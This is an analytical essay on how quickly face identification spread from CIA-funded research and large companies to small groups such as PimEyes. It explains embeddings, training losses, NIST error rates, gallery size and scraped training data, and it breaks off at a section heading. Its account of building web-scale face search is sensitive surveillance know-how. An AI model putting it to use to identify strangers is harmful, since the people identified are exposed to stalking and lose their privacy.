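# How fast dangerous AI capabilities spread from frontier actors to small groups: the case of face identification

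## How face identification works and how its spread is measured

Face identification uses a computer to find out who someone is by comparing a photograph of their face with a large collection of other photographs. Research on it began in the United States with secret government money. In *A Facial Recognition Project Report*, the mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe (1963) set out a plan for a simple face recognition machine, addressed to the King-Hurley Research Group, a front for the Central Intelligence Agency. By March 1964 he had concluded that recognising faces across a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art". Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, a survey of the field's datasets, put his pace at about 40 pictures an hour.

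In 2017 two graduates of a Polish technical university, Lukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, launched a face search engine called PimEyes. They had built it as a hobby, according to a Polish blog cited in a press report in the AI Incident Database. Five years later anyone could use it for $29.99 a month. For *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022), the New York Times searched PimEyes for the faces of a dozen of its journalists. Each search took seconds, and the site found photographs of every journalist, including some they had never seen.

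Two people working for fun could now do a task that a CIA-funded programme had failed to do. Once a frontier actor (a government, company or laboratory among the first to have a capability) can do something dangerous, how long is it before a small group can do it too? The same question applies to other AI capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A small group means an individual, a handful of people or a small firm, without the budget of a state or a large company. For face identification, the answer depends on how a search works, because its steps require different things, which became available at different times.

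### From a photograph to a name

The term "face recognition" covers two tasks. Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification compares one face with many to find a match. Raji and Fried describe these tasks as one-to-one and one-to-many matching.

First, software detects the face by finding it in the picture and drawing a box around it. Detectors make mistakes. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) wanted a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr for *The MegaFace Benchmark*. They estimated that up to a fifth of detections might be false, so they kept downloading until they had about 1.3 million.

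The software then aligns each face by locating a few landmarks and using them to bring the face into roughly the same position and size as the others. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a method that researchers still use in 2026, uses five facial points and crops each face to 112 by 112 pixels.

In the third and most important step, a neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings of the same person's photographs lie close together, and those of different people lie far apart. ArcFace embeddings have 512 numbers. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes an earlier system, built at Google, whose embeddings have 128. Unlike Bledsoe's measurements, which were distances between features that a person could point to on a face, the numbers in an embedding have no individual meaning, and only their overall pattern matters.

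Training is what gives the embedding this property. Schroff and colleagues fed their network photographs in threes: an anchor *a*, a second picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing f(x) for the embedding of photograph x, they adjusted the network until, as far as possible,

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where α is a safety margin, which they set at 0.2. In words, the two pictures of one person must be closer together than either is to a stranger, with some room to spare. They then tested the network on people who did not appear in the training photographs at all, and it still worked. That matters a great deal for how the capability spreads, since whoever holds a trained network can point it at any population they have pictures of.

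Next comes the comparison. The collection that a system searches is its gallery: photographs linked to names or to web pages, with an embedding stored for each. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides by the product of their vector lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are nearly perpendicular, which indicates little similarity. FaceNet uses squared distance instead, but its embeddings all have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ and both measures rank the gallery in the same order.

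Verification now needs only one comparison. If the similarity clears a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. Identification has to rank the whole gallery from most to least similar. In practice, programs shorten the search by sorting the stored embeddings into groups in advance and searching only the promising groups. *The Faiss Library* (2024) describes a free software package that does this. It takes embeddings from any source and returns the stored ones closest to a query.

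How the ranked list is used depends on the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes two ways of running them. A border agency checking travellers against a watchlist sets a high threshold, because most travellers are not on the watchlist and should not produce a match. A detective with a crime-scene picture sets the threshold at zero and looks through the top candidates by eye. With that setting, the system returns candidates even if the person in the picture is not in the gallery, in which case all of them are wrong.

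The last step is finding the name, which the algorithm does not supply. Each photograph in a police gallery is linked to a record, while those in a gallery from the open web are linked to pages. Clearview AI, a New York start-up that sells face search to police, told ID Tech, for *Clearview Doesn't Know How Many Individuals Are in Its Database*, that its system has no concept of an identity and returns only an ordered list of photographs. The owner of PimEyes told The New York Times much the same about his site, comparing it to a card catalogue of web addresses. The searcher follows a link and looks for the name in the caption, the byline or the staff page.

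Training a network takes far more computing than running it. Schroff and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers, and Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace on four high-end graphics processors. Running ArcFace takes a 250-megabyte file and 15.4 milliseconds per face, which is several thousand times faster than Bledsoe's 40 pictures an hour. NIST found that graphics processors were indispensable for training networks but unnecessary for running them. On a single core of an ordinary 2016 server, the algorithms it tested took between 20 milliseconds and a second to process a face.

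### What a gallery of 3 billion does to a small error rate

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly labels as matches. The expected number of false matches in a search is this rate multiplied by the size of the gallery. Clearview's gallery can serve as an example of size. The company's promotional material claimed more than 3 billion images, according to the article *Steal Your Face*.

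A search of 3 billion photographs returns about 3,000 wrong matches at a false match rate of one in a million, and about 3 at a rate of one in a billion. Someone trying to identify a stranger can look into three candidates in an evening, but a list of 3,000 is too long for them to pick out the right photograph, if it is there at all.

Early deep-learning systems fell far short of this. At the time, researchers judged their work mostly on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a verification test with 13,000 photographs, where the best programs scored above 99%. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues pointed out that programs with such scores usually had false match rates of 1% to 5%. They built a harder test, in which the system had to find the right photograph among up to a million pictures of other people, called "distractors". Programs that scored above 95% with ten distractors ranked the right person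 first only 35% to 75% of the time with a million.

NIST's figures from late 2018 show how much face identification had improved. Its testers ran 331,254 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 26.1 million police photographs, which made about 8.6 trillion comparisons. As the testers tightened the match threshold, one leading algorithm's misses stayed fairly steady until false matches fell to about 828 in total, or roughly one in 10 billion comparisons.

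| False match rate | Where the rate comes from | Expected false matches among 3 billion photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Low end for top programs on the small test, per Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | Strict setting for a gallery of a million faces | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | Illustration | 3 |
| 1 in 10 billion | A leading algorithm on police photographs, per NIST | 0.3 |

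The arithmetic treats every comparison as independent, but real errors cluster. A single lookalike with fifty photographs online can produce fifty false matches, and nearly every algorithm confuses identical twins. A more serious problem is that the bottom row comes from police photographs, taken face-on with an attendant present, and pictures from the web are of lower quality. NIST also tested photojournalism and amateur snapshots, with thresholds that let only one search in a hundred produce a false positive. At those thresholds, eight leading algorithms missed 31% to 38% of the people they should have found, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% for police photographs.

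So a web-scale search engine that used a strict threshold in 2018 would have missed about a third of its targets, and probably more, since its gallery would have been far bigger than NIST's. A search engine can avoid many of these misses by showing a ranked list and letting the user choose. Without a threshold, the same eight algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only 3% to 9% of searches of web-style photographs.

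Ranking also loses less accuracy as the gallery grows. The correct photograph only has to outscore every wrong one, and with good algorithms and good photographs it usually does so by a wide margin. NIST found that the most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches with 640,000 people in the gallery and 0.31% with 12 million. This miss rate grew roughly as the gallery size raised to the power 0.06. If that relationship held up to 3 billion people, which is not safe to assume, the miss rate would rise by only about another 40%.

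Poor photographs can end this tolerance abruptly. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that once a search photograph is blurry or small enough, wrong people start to outrank the right one and the error rate rises sharply. The same study found that the groups with the most errors in verification are not those with the most in identification, so a false match rate measured on pairs is only a rough guide to how a search will perform.

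People choosing among search results can also pick the wrong face, and a bigger gallery makes this more likely because it contains closer lookalikes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched for eight people in galleries from which they had removed those people's own photographs. The closest match, necessarily a different person, had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with 500 photographs, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000. They then had student volunteers study a person's face and try to pick it out of a lineup of six. When the lineup contained the lookalike from the largest gallery instead of the real person, the students chose the lookalike 20% of the time, compared with 8% to 9% for lookalikes from the smaller galleries. The exact size of this increase is doubtful because the study used only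 eight faces and the largest gallery came from a later release of the dataset. However, an increase with gallery size agrees with earlier work on algorithms, and Argueta and colleagues note that some operational galleries now exceed 70 billion images.

Accuracy has kept improving. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC when false positives are limited to one search in a thousand. NEC's best miss rate at that setting in 2018 was 5.8%, although the two figures may not come from the same set of photographs. Independent tests have not kept pace with the size of galleries. The largest search in NIST's current programme covers 12 million identities, according to the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026), so accuracy on billions of web pictures can only be extrapolated from smaller tests or taken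 from companies' own claims.

Storage, by contrast, was never much of an obstacle. An embedding of 512 numbers at four bytes each takes 2,048 bytes, so 3 billion of them take about 6.1 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Compressing each embedding to 64 bytes loses some accuracy but reduces the total to 192 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server. Many of NIST's police photographs are 18 to 36 kilobytes each, and 3 billion photographs of that size would fill 54 to 108 terabytes, but a search engine can store links to photographs instead.

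Fast search at this scale takes engineering. Comparing a query with every embedding in the example takes about 1.5 trillion multiplications. Clearview's head of machine learning, Terence Liu, said in Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search* that keeping the company's whole database in memory was too expensive, and that fast search became a research problem somewhere above 1 billion images. His solution keeps the embeddings on disk and searches only the most likely groups. It relies largely on two free packages, Faiss and the storage engine RocksDB, and the company claimed it cut computing costs by 80%, as Biometric Update reported in *Clearview's new storage system reduces stress on CPUs for database scalability*. Since one employee can solve the problem with free software and a few months of tuning, it may slow a small group down but is unlikely to stop it.

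### Six inputs

Anyone who wants to run such a search needs six things, or inputs:

- a method, meaning knowledge of how to design and train a network that produces good embeddings;
- training data, meaning many photographs sorted by person, though the people's names are unnecessary;
- computing power, or compute, in large amounts to train the network and in smaller amounts to run it over the gallery;
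- a trained model, the file of parameters that training produces;
- a gallery that covers the people the searcher wants to find;
- willingness to build the thing and let others use it, in the face of law, company policy and public disapproval.

Training data and galleries both consist of face images, but they have different requirements. Training requires many pictures per person but can work with relatively few people. The main ArcFace training set, for example, holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. A gallery can work with one usable picture per person, but it must include the person being searched for, because even a better algorithm cannot find someone who is not in it.

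Some inputs can replace others. A group that obtains a trained model no longer needs training data or the compute for training, and needs only enough of the method to use the model correctly. Deng and colleagues published their trained models along with their code and data, so other groups could skip the most expensive part of the work. No other input can replace the gallery or willingness. Apart from such substitutions, a group gets the capability on the day it obtains the last of the six inputs. Studying only the most visible input, usually the model, can therefore give a date that is wrong by years.

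The same list applies to other dangerous capabilities, except that they need something other than the gallery used in face search. A biological weapon, for example, needs physical materials and somewhere to work with them.

Who can use the trained model depends mainly on who holds the file. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests or cut off users.

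### Lag

The lag is the time between a frontier actor reaching a level of capability and another stated actor reaching the same level. If A is the frontier actor, B the follower and c the level, then

lag = t_B(c) − t_A(c)

A lag is meaningless until A, B and c are specified, and much disagreement about how fast AI spreads comes from people defining them differently without saying so. It helps to mark four points in a capability's spread: the first demonstration by anyone, the first system elsewhere that matches it, the first system that a small group can use, and wide use.

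The measured time for face recognition to spread depends heavily on which start and end points are chosen. More than half a century passed between Bledsoe's first attempts and PimEyes. That interval makes the spread look slow, but it doesn't fit the definition, because Bledsoe never reached PimEyes's level. A fairer start is 2014, when Facebook's DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and, according to Raji and Fried, became the first system to approach human performance. PimEyes followed three years later. Even this comparison is loose, because DeepFace's score was for verifying whether two photos show the same person, while PimEyes searches a gallery of photos.

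The lag can be shorter still when it is measured to the first equal system elsewhere. Google published FaceNet in 2015. By the end of that year a much smaller company, NTechLab, had entered the million-distractor test. Its system put the right celebrity first 73% of the time, against 70% for Google's, although it was trained on 18 million photographs and Google's on more than 500 million. On that measure the lag was under a year. On a second set of photographs, in which people had aged between pictures, Google's system scored 75% and NTechLab's 53%. NTechLab had not caught up at that level of capability, so the measured lag depends on the choice of c.

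The end date is just as hard to choose. PimEyes existed in 2017, but its owner's claim of tens of thousands of subscribers dates from 2022. A police force worried about one determined stalker should measure to 2017, while a legislator worried about the end of anonymity in public places might reasonably measure to 2022.

Secrecy makes the dates even less certain. An intelligence agency may have a capability for years before anyone demonstrates it in public, in which case the true lag is longer than the measured one. A small group may also not disclose what it has built, in which case the true lag is shorter. Language models are easier to date, because researchers can run open-weight and closed models on the same public tests and state the gap in months. However, this gap measures only test scores, and a trained model is only one of the six inputs.

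## Published methods, from government programmes to open research

The method was the first of the six inputs that outsiders could get for free. In 1967, probably the most advanced face recognition study was secret, and the US government had apparently paid for it. By 2015, Facebook, Google and a university in Hong Kong had published far better methods in papers that anyone could download.

### Bledsoe's measurements

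In 1963, Bledsoe proposed to the CIA's front company that a computer store photographs of only ten people and then recognise new photographs of them. *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* (Raviv, 2020) reports that thirteen months later the computer could not recognise any of them. Bledsoe's company, Panoramic Research, then tried to write a program that would find noses and lips from patterns of light and dark, but this mostly failed too.

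The project started to work when people took over the task of locating facial features. An operator laid each photograph on an $18,000 electronic tablet and used a stylus to mark features such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes. The computer then calculated 20 distances from these points, such as the width of the mouth. The University of Texas at Austin's *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* describes how the program corrected for turned heads, which change all the distances. The program estimated the angle of the head, then converted the distances to those of a frontal view using a standard head that Bledsoe had derived from measurements of seven real ones. To identify someone, the computer compared their 20 distances with those it held for each known person and returned the closest records. Modern systems still use this method, but they compare embeddings instead of distances.

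People could enter the points for 40 pictures an hour. According to Raviv, students entered about 2,000 images in late 1965. At 40 an hour, one person would need 665,000 hours, or more than 300 years of full-time work, to enter the 26.6 million police photographs that NIST used for its main test in 2018.

Bledsoe's best result came in 1967, in a study with Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute. They took two photographs each of about 400 men and had the computer match them. The fastest of three people took six hours to match a subset of 100 faces, and the computer did a similar task in about three minutes. Hart told Raviv that the paper stayed unpublished for "government reasons".

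Secrecy kept this result from other researchers, but they worked on the problem anyway. In 1970 Bledsoe complained that a rival at Bell Labs, Leon Harmon, would publish weaker work and still be almost ten years behind by 1975. Harmon's work later appeared on the cover of *Scientific American*. In 1973 the Japanese computer scientist Takeo Kanade improved on Bledsoe's work in one important way, with a program that found the eyes, nose and mouth without human help. Kanade had 850 digitised photographs and did not need Bledsoe's unpublished paper.

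### Eigenfaces

A list of 20 distances leaves out most of the information in a photograph. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the whole picture instead. They treated a photograph as a list of brightness values, one for each pixel, so a picture of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 16,384 numbers. Since all faces look broadly alike, far fewer numbers should be enough to tell them apart.

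Turk and Pentland first calculated the average of their training photographs. They then calculated the main patterns in which the photographs differed from that average. Each pattern is itself a picture, rather like a ghostly face, and they called it an eigenface. Any face is roughly the average plus a mixture of eigenfaces:

face ≈ average + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K

Here u₁ to u_K are the eigenfaces, and the weights w₁ to w_K are the amounts of each in the mixture. The weights describe the person. To identify a new photograph, the computer calculates its weights and looks for the known person whose weights are closest. For a group of 16 people, Turk and Pentland used seven eigenfaces, which reduced each photograph from 16,384 numbers to seven.

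Finding the eigenfaces directly would require calculations on a table of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers. The paper describes a shortcut that gets the same answer from a table with one row and one column per training photograph, in this case 16 by 16. Recognition then took about 0.4 seconds on an office workstation.

Turk and Pentland's tests on about 2,500 images of their 16 subjects showed that the method was fragile. It named the right person 96% of the time when the lighting changed and 85% when the head was at a different angle, but only 64% when the head was larger or smaller in the picture. Eigenfaces compare pictures pixel by pixel, so a change of size can line up the nose in one picture with the cheek in another. The test was also easy, because the few subjects were cooperative and photographed in a laboratory.

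The paper did, though, describe the method completely. It gave every equation and a six-step procedure that a reader with a workstation and some photographs could follow. A few years later, government testers used it to write their own version as a baseline for judging other programs. Taylor (2024), in *FRT in 'Bloom'*, writes that the system that compared the crowd at the 2001 Super Bowl with police photographs can also be traced to this work.

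### FERET and the public tests

By the early 1990s researchers had several face recognition methods but no good way to compare them. Most groups took their own photographs, usually of fewer than 50 people, and many reported recognition rates above 95%. The US Department of Defense wanted software to help police, intelligence and security staff, so it paid for a common test. Its counterdrug office ran the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme from 1993 to 1998 and spent more than $6.5 million on it, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*.

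The office spent some of the money on research, awarding five contracts from 24 proposals, mostly to universities. One went to Alex Pentland's group at MIT, two years after the eigenfaces paper. Bledsoe's sponsors had kept the research they funded secret, but the counterdrug office was paying academics whose careers depended on publishing.

The programme also produced a shared set of photographs. In 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, a team led from George Mason University took 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Some people came back more than a year later, which let researchers study for the first time how a face changes over such a period. The programme sent more than 100 outside groups the part of the collection meant for developing algorithms. Under NIST's terms, recipients could not pass the images on and could print no more than 15 in a publication. The sponsor therefore had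 some idea of who held the photographs, but could not control what people learned from them.

FERET also tested face recognition programs. They had to find people in a gallery of 316 in August 1994 and a gallery of 817 in March 1995. The September 1996 test matched 3,323 images against 3,816, which required more than 12.6 million comparisons. Programs were scored separately on photographs taken on the same day, on different days, more than a year apart and under different lighting. Groups with FERET contracts had to take part. Several others, including Michigan State University, the University of Maryland and the company Excalibur, took part without FERET funding.

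FERET made face recognition much easier to work on. Before it, a graduate student with a new idea had to recruit volunteers, photograph them under controlled lighting and label the pictures, and the results were hard to compare with anyone else's. Afterwards the student could request the photographs and compare results with those of the best groups in the country. Raji and Fried credit the combination of data, competitions and research money with igniting academic interest. NIST's history describes many FERET algorithms as the foundation of commercial systems, though this is the programme's side judging its own success. Published research on faces was already two decades old when FERET started, so the programme enlarged an existing field. It also gave that field a government's goal, since academics were now competing to pick a suspect out of a gallery.

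Commercial products followed, and NIST began testing them in 2000. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required testing under the USA Patriot Act, and 14 companies signed up for the 2002 round, as Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported. P. Jonathon Phillips, the engineer in charge, had also run FERET. The vendor tests spread a different kind of knowledge from FERET's, because companies submitted software and received scores. The public learned how well face recognition worked but not how any product did it.

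About fifty years after Bledsoe's secret contract, American intelligence agencies were again paying for work on the same problem, this time openly. From 2015 to 2017 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, organised a contest in which anyone could run an algorithm on images that NIST supplied and submit the output for scoring.

### Deep learning

Progress had slowed by then. Programs that did well on posed photographs still failed when the light changed, the head turned or the person put on glasses. In most of these programs, a researcher had chosen what to measure. The eigenfaces method derived its measurements from the data, but it could only represent a face by adding and subtracting fixed patterns.

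A deep neural network passes a picture through many layers of calculation, each working on the output of the one before. Training adjusts the numbers in all the layers together. If the training photographs show the same people in many poses and lighting conditions, the network produces measurements that vary little with pose and lighting but a lot from person to person. Training requires a huge number of photographs because there are so many numbers to adjust.

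Taigman, Yang and colleagues showed how well this worked for faces in *DeepFace* (2014). Their program, built at Facebook, first located 67 points on a face and used a three-dimensional model to turn the face towards the camera. A nine-layer network with more than 120 million adjustable numbers then processed the result. They trained the network on four million images of about 4,000 people to identify which of them a picture showed. Afterwards they ignored the final layer, which was specific to those people, and used the output of the layer before it as an embedding for any face. DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, making 27% fewer errors than the previous best.

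The paper explains how to close most of the gap between machines and people in face recognition, although its introduction says that this gap "serves as a buffer from having to deal with" the technology's far-reaching social implications.

Facebook lost its lead to a university group in December 2014, when a paper by Yi Sun, Xiaogang Wang and Xiaoou Tang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported 99.47% accuracy. Their error rate of 0.53% was a fifth of Facebook's 2.65%. According to Schroff and colleagues, the system combined 25 fairly small networks, each processing a different patch of the face. Google's FaceNet then scored 99.63% in 2015, a slight lead given the 0.09-point margin of uncertainty on that figure. The test also had little room left to measure improvement, since five of the 13 same-person pairs that FaceNet appeared to get wrong were labelling mistakes in the test.

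### Two formulas for training

FaceNet's main contribution was a simpler way of training, on triplets of photographs. Schroff and colleagues turned the condition that each triplet should meet into a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing and that training then reduces:

L = Σ [ ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α ]₊

The sum runs over all triplets. *a* and *p* show the same person, *n* shows a different person, and α is the margin of 0.2.

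- ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² is the squared distance between the two pictures of one person. Reducing the loss pulls them together.
- ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² is the squared distance to the stranger. It has a minus sign, so reducing the loss pushes the stranger away.
- The brackets with the small plus sign replace any negative result with zero, so a triplet that already meets the condition has no further effect.

Suppose the matching pictures are 0.5 apart and the stranger's picture is 0.6 away. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training continues to separate them. If the stranger's picture is 0.9 away, the sum is −0.2, which counts as a loss of zero.

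The formula is easy to copy but awkward to use. Most random triplets already have a loss of zero, so processing them wastes computation. Choosing the hardest strangers can make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues described how they avoided this by choosing strangers who were farther away than the matching picture but still inside the margin, from batches of about 1,800 faces with around 40 faces per person. Advice like this can save people who copy the method weeks of failed training runs.

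ArcFace, which Deng and colleagues published in 2018, avoids triplets altogether. It returns to DeepFace's task of naming the person in each training picture. For every person in the training set, the network keeps a central direction, and it compares each picture's embedding with all of these directions at once. The loss for one picture is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

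- θ_y is the angle between the picture's embedding and the direction of the right person, *y*.
- θ_j is the angle to another person, *j*, and the sum covers everyone else in the training set.
- The fraction works as a probability that the picture shows the right person. Taking −log of it makes the loss small when the probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0.
- m is the angular margin, usually 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. Adding it makes the right person look farther away than they are, so the network has to do better than merely getting the answer right.
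- s is a scaling factor, usually 64. Cosines only run from −1 to 1, and without the scaling no person could stand out from tens of thousands of others.

Without the margin, a picture 40 degrees from the right person and 60 degrees from the only serious rival has a loss of practically zero, so training would leave it where it is. With the margin, the formula treats 40 degrees as about 69, the loss rises to about 8.7, and training keeps pulling the picture towards the right person. This produces tight, well-separated clusters, which matter most when a gallery is full of lookalikes. After training, a search doesn't use the margin or the scaling, only the cosine between two embeddings.

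Removing *m* and *s* and replacing the cosines with the network's raw scores gives the loss that Taigman and colleagues published in 2014. An important advance in face recognition consisted of changing a few lines of that formula.

### What a reader could rebuild

A competent programmer could write a working training program from these papers. Taigman and colleagues gave the size and number of the filters in their network's early layers and explained how to rotate faces to a frontal view. Schroff and colleagues listed every layer of two networks, along with the margin, batch size and initial learning rate used in training.

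Neither company released the photographs or the trained network with its paper. Google also kept its face detector private. FaceNet scored 98.87% with a simple crop from the centre of each test picture. The proprietary detector raised that to 99.63%, removing two-thirds of the remaining errors. A reader who followed the paper exactly but used a poor detector would have got a noticeably worse system and might not have known why.

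Google's huge collection of photographs gave it less of an advantage than its size suggests. Schroff and colleagues trained one of their smaller networks on different amounts of data and measured the share of matching pairs it accepted when it wrongly accepted one non-matching pair in a thousand. The network accepted 76.3% after training on 2.6 million images, 85.1% with 26 million, and only 86.2% with 260 million. They noted that the effect might be larger for bigger networks, but competitors could now see, without paying for the experiment themselves, that a tenth of Google's data would bring most of the benefit.

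The code, data and trained models released with ArcFace later filled most of these gaps.

### How many developers caught up

NIST's tests give a rough count of the organisations that had mastered these methods. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the one-to-many test of 2018, which developers anywhere in the world could enter free of charge. They submitted compiled programs, which NIST could run but not inspect. NIST ran 127 of them on its own computers, using photographs it had withheld from the developers so that nobody could raise a score by training on the test.

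The main gallery held 12 million people. NIST also repeated its October 2013 test exactly, with 1.6 million people in the gallery, so results nearly five years apart can be compared directly.

| How the test counted a miss | Best in October 2013 | Best in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the top 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) |
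| Right person below a threshold that lets one search in a thousand produce a false positive | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) |

NIST (2018) announced that face recognition software had become 20 times better. The improvement was about that large in the first two rows, which apply to a detective looking through a list of candidates. It was sixfold in the third row, which applies to an automatic watchlist.

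Grother and colleagues counted at least 28 developers whose algorithms beat the best one of late 2013, while NIST's press release put the number at about 25. By either count, more than half of the roughly 40 developers in the test had beaten a record set less than five years earlier. By the earlier definition, the lag between the 2013 record and the 28th developer to beat it was at most 56 months. It was probably shorter, because some developers could have beaten the record well before NIST tested them.

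A new method explains this better than gradual catching up does. Between 2010 and 2013, NEC reduced its misses by about 30% and the other active developers by around 10%. After 2013, companies replaced their old algorithms with convolutional neural networks, the kind of network FaceNet uses. Grother and colleagues attribute the later gains to this change. Publication does not explain all of the improvement, since larger photograph collections and faster processors arrived in the same years. But it is hard to see how more than two dozen competing companies could have made the same switch so quickly if each had had to discover the method itself.

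All the developers had access to the same publications, but their products differed widely in accuracy. In the same test, error rates ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues warned that some products were too poor to deploy. The differences therefore had to come from things the papers did not supply, such as photographs and engineering skill, or from companies that had not yet adopted the published methods.

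The field has kept growing. Taylor gives later totals of 203 algorithms from more than fifty companies, in countries from Lithuania to Taiwan, and lists Clearview AI among the entrants. Accuracy at strict thresholds has improved most. In June 2018 the best program missed 10.7% of people in a gallery of 12 million, with false positives limited to one search in a thousand. By 2024 NEC's miss rate at that limit was 0.15%, though the photographs may have been different. The largest gallery has not grown since 2018, so the test has become easier relative to what the best programs can do.

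One objection to using these counts is that almost all the entrants were companies with money. In 2018 there were 39 commercial developers and one university. Grother and colleagues say the entrants included most of the industry but only a tiny minority of academic researchers. Entry was free, but adapting a program to NIST's system took paid engineering time. Hobbyists had little reason to do that work, while a company could hope to win customers with a good ranking.

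The objection is correct, though limited, and 28 is not a count of small groups. The test also does not record entrants' staff or budgets, so it cannot show how much the cheapest successful entry cost. Entrants clearly did not have to be large companies to do well. SIAT, a state-funded Chinese research institute, produced the 10.7% result and beat both Yitu and Microsoft at that setting, though it is not a small group either.

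The count also leaves out everyone who built a system and never entered it, which includes most universities and anybody working in private. A small group doesn't need to match Microsoft to be dangerous. Someone who wants to identify a stranger, and can look through a page of results by eye, could do a good deal of harm with a program no better than the best of 2013, if it worked on ordinary snapshots. The early success of NTechLab and PimEyes is better evidence about small groups than any total from NIST. The NIST results do establish that by 2018 knowledge of the method gave no developer much protection from competitors. A small group that had read the same papers still needed photographs to train on and computers to do the training.

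## Training photographs, from paid sittings to web scraping

By late 2014 anyone could read how to train a face network, but few people had the photographs to do it. In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) wrote that in face recognition "data is more important than algorithm". They noted that good free software for training neural networks already existed, but that no research team had made a large collection of faces public. Over the next seven years, universities and companies released collections of half a million faces, then 10 million, then 260 million. They scraped nearly all of these images, which means they copied them from websites automatically and in bulk.

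### Why a network needs so many faces

A training set needs several photographs of each person, so that the network learns to ignore changes in lighting, pose and age. It also needs many people, so that the network learns what separates one face from another. A network trained on a thousand photographs each of ten people could learn to tell them apart by their hairlines or glasses and then fail on everybody else.

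Large networks also need large collections because they can memorise small ones. Over 95% of DeepFace's parameters were in its later layers, and Taigman and colleagues wrote that they could use three of those layers only because they had so many labelled photographs.

*Targeting Ultimate Accuracy* (2015) measured the effect of additional training data by training three networks and testing them on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The error rate was 3.1% after training on 150,000 photographs of 1,500 people, 1.35% with 450,000 photographs of 9,000 people, and 0.87% with 1.2 million photographs of 18,000 people. The numbers of photographs and people rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

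Faces are easy to download from the internet, as Yi and colleagues pointed out, but a random collection of them is nearly impossible to label by person. Facebook had an advantage because its users' profile pictures were already attached to accounts. Raji and Fried trace DeepFace's training photographs to those pictures.

By 2015 the big companies were far ahead in the number of photographs they could train on. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists a Facebook training set of 500 million photographs of 10 million people, and a Google set of 200 million photographs of 8 million people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, which anyone could download, had 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, or about two per person. *Web-Scale Training for Face Identification* (2015), a Facebook paper, reported that accuracy could level off as the training set grew, and proposed choosing the photographs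 less randomly to prevent this.

### From volunteers to the open web

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, which contain about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. They divided this history into four periods, the last three of which begin with the FERET photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and DeepFace.

| Period | Datasets created | Average images | Average people |
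|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996 to 2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007 to 2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

The counts in the table add up to 120, so some of the 133 datasets are missing from it. A few very large datasets also dominate the averages. Celeb 500K, a dataset from 2018, has 50 million images, about 42% of all the images in the last period.

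The way researchers obtained faces changed along with the numbers. In the first two periods they usually organised photo shoots, and some paid their sitters. The papers often recorded that people had consented. For its 2000 test, NIST used unpaid volunteers and told them what the photographs were for. Several groups sent their datasets on hard drives, which made copying slow and costly.

Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, took its faces from Yahoo News instead of paid sittings. Later collections drew on Google Images, YouTube and Flickr, while a few groups filmed passers-by in a café, on a campus or in a public square. To add children to one dataset, researchers searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager". Web photographs were cheaper than sittings and much more varied, which made them better for training. But researchers could not ask hundreds of thousands of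 strangers for permission, and most stopped trying.

### How public collections grew

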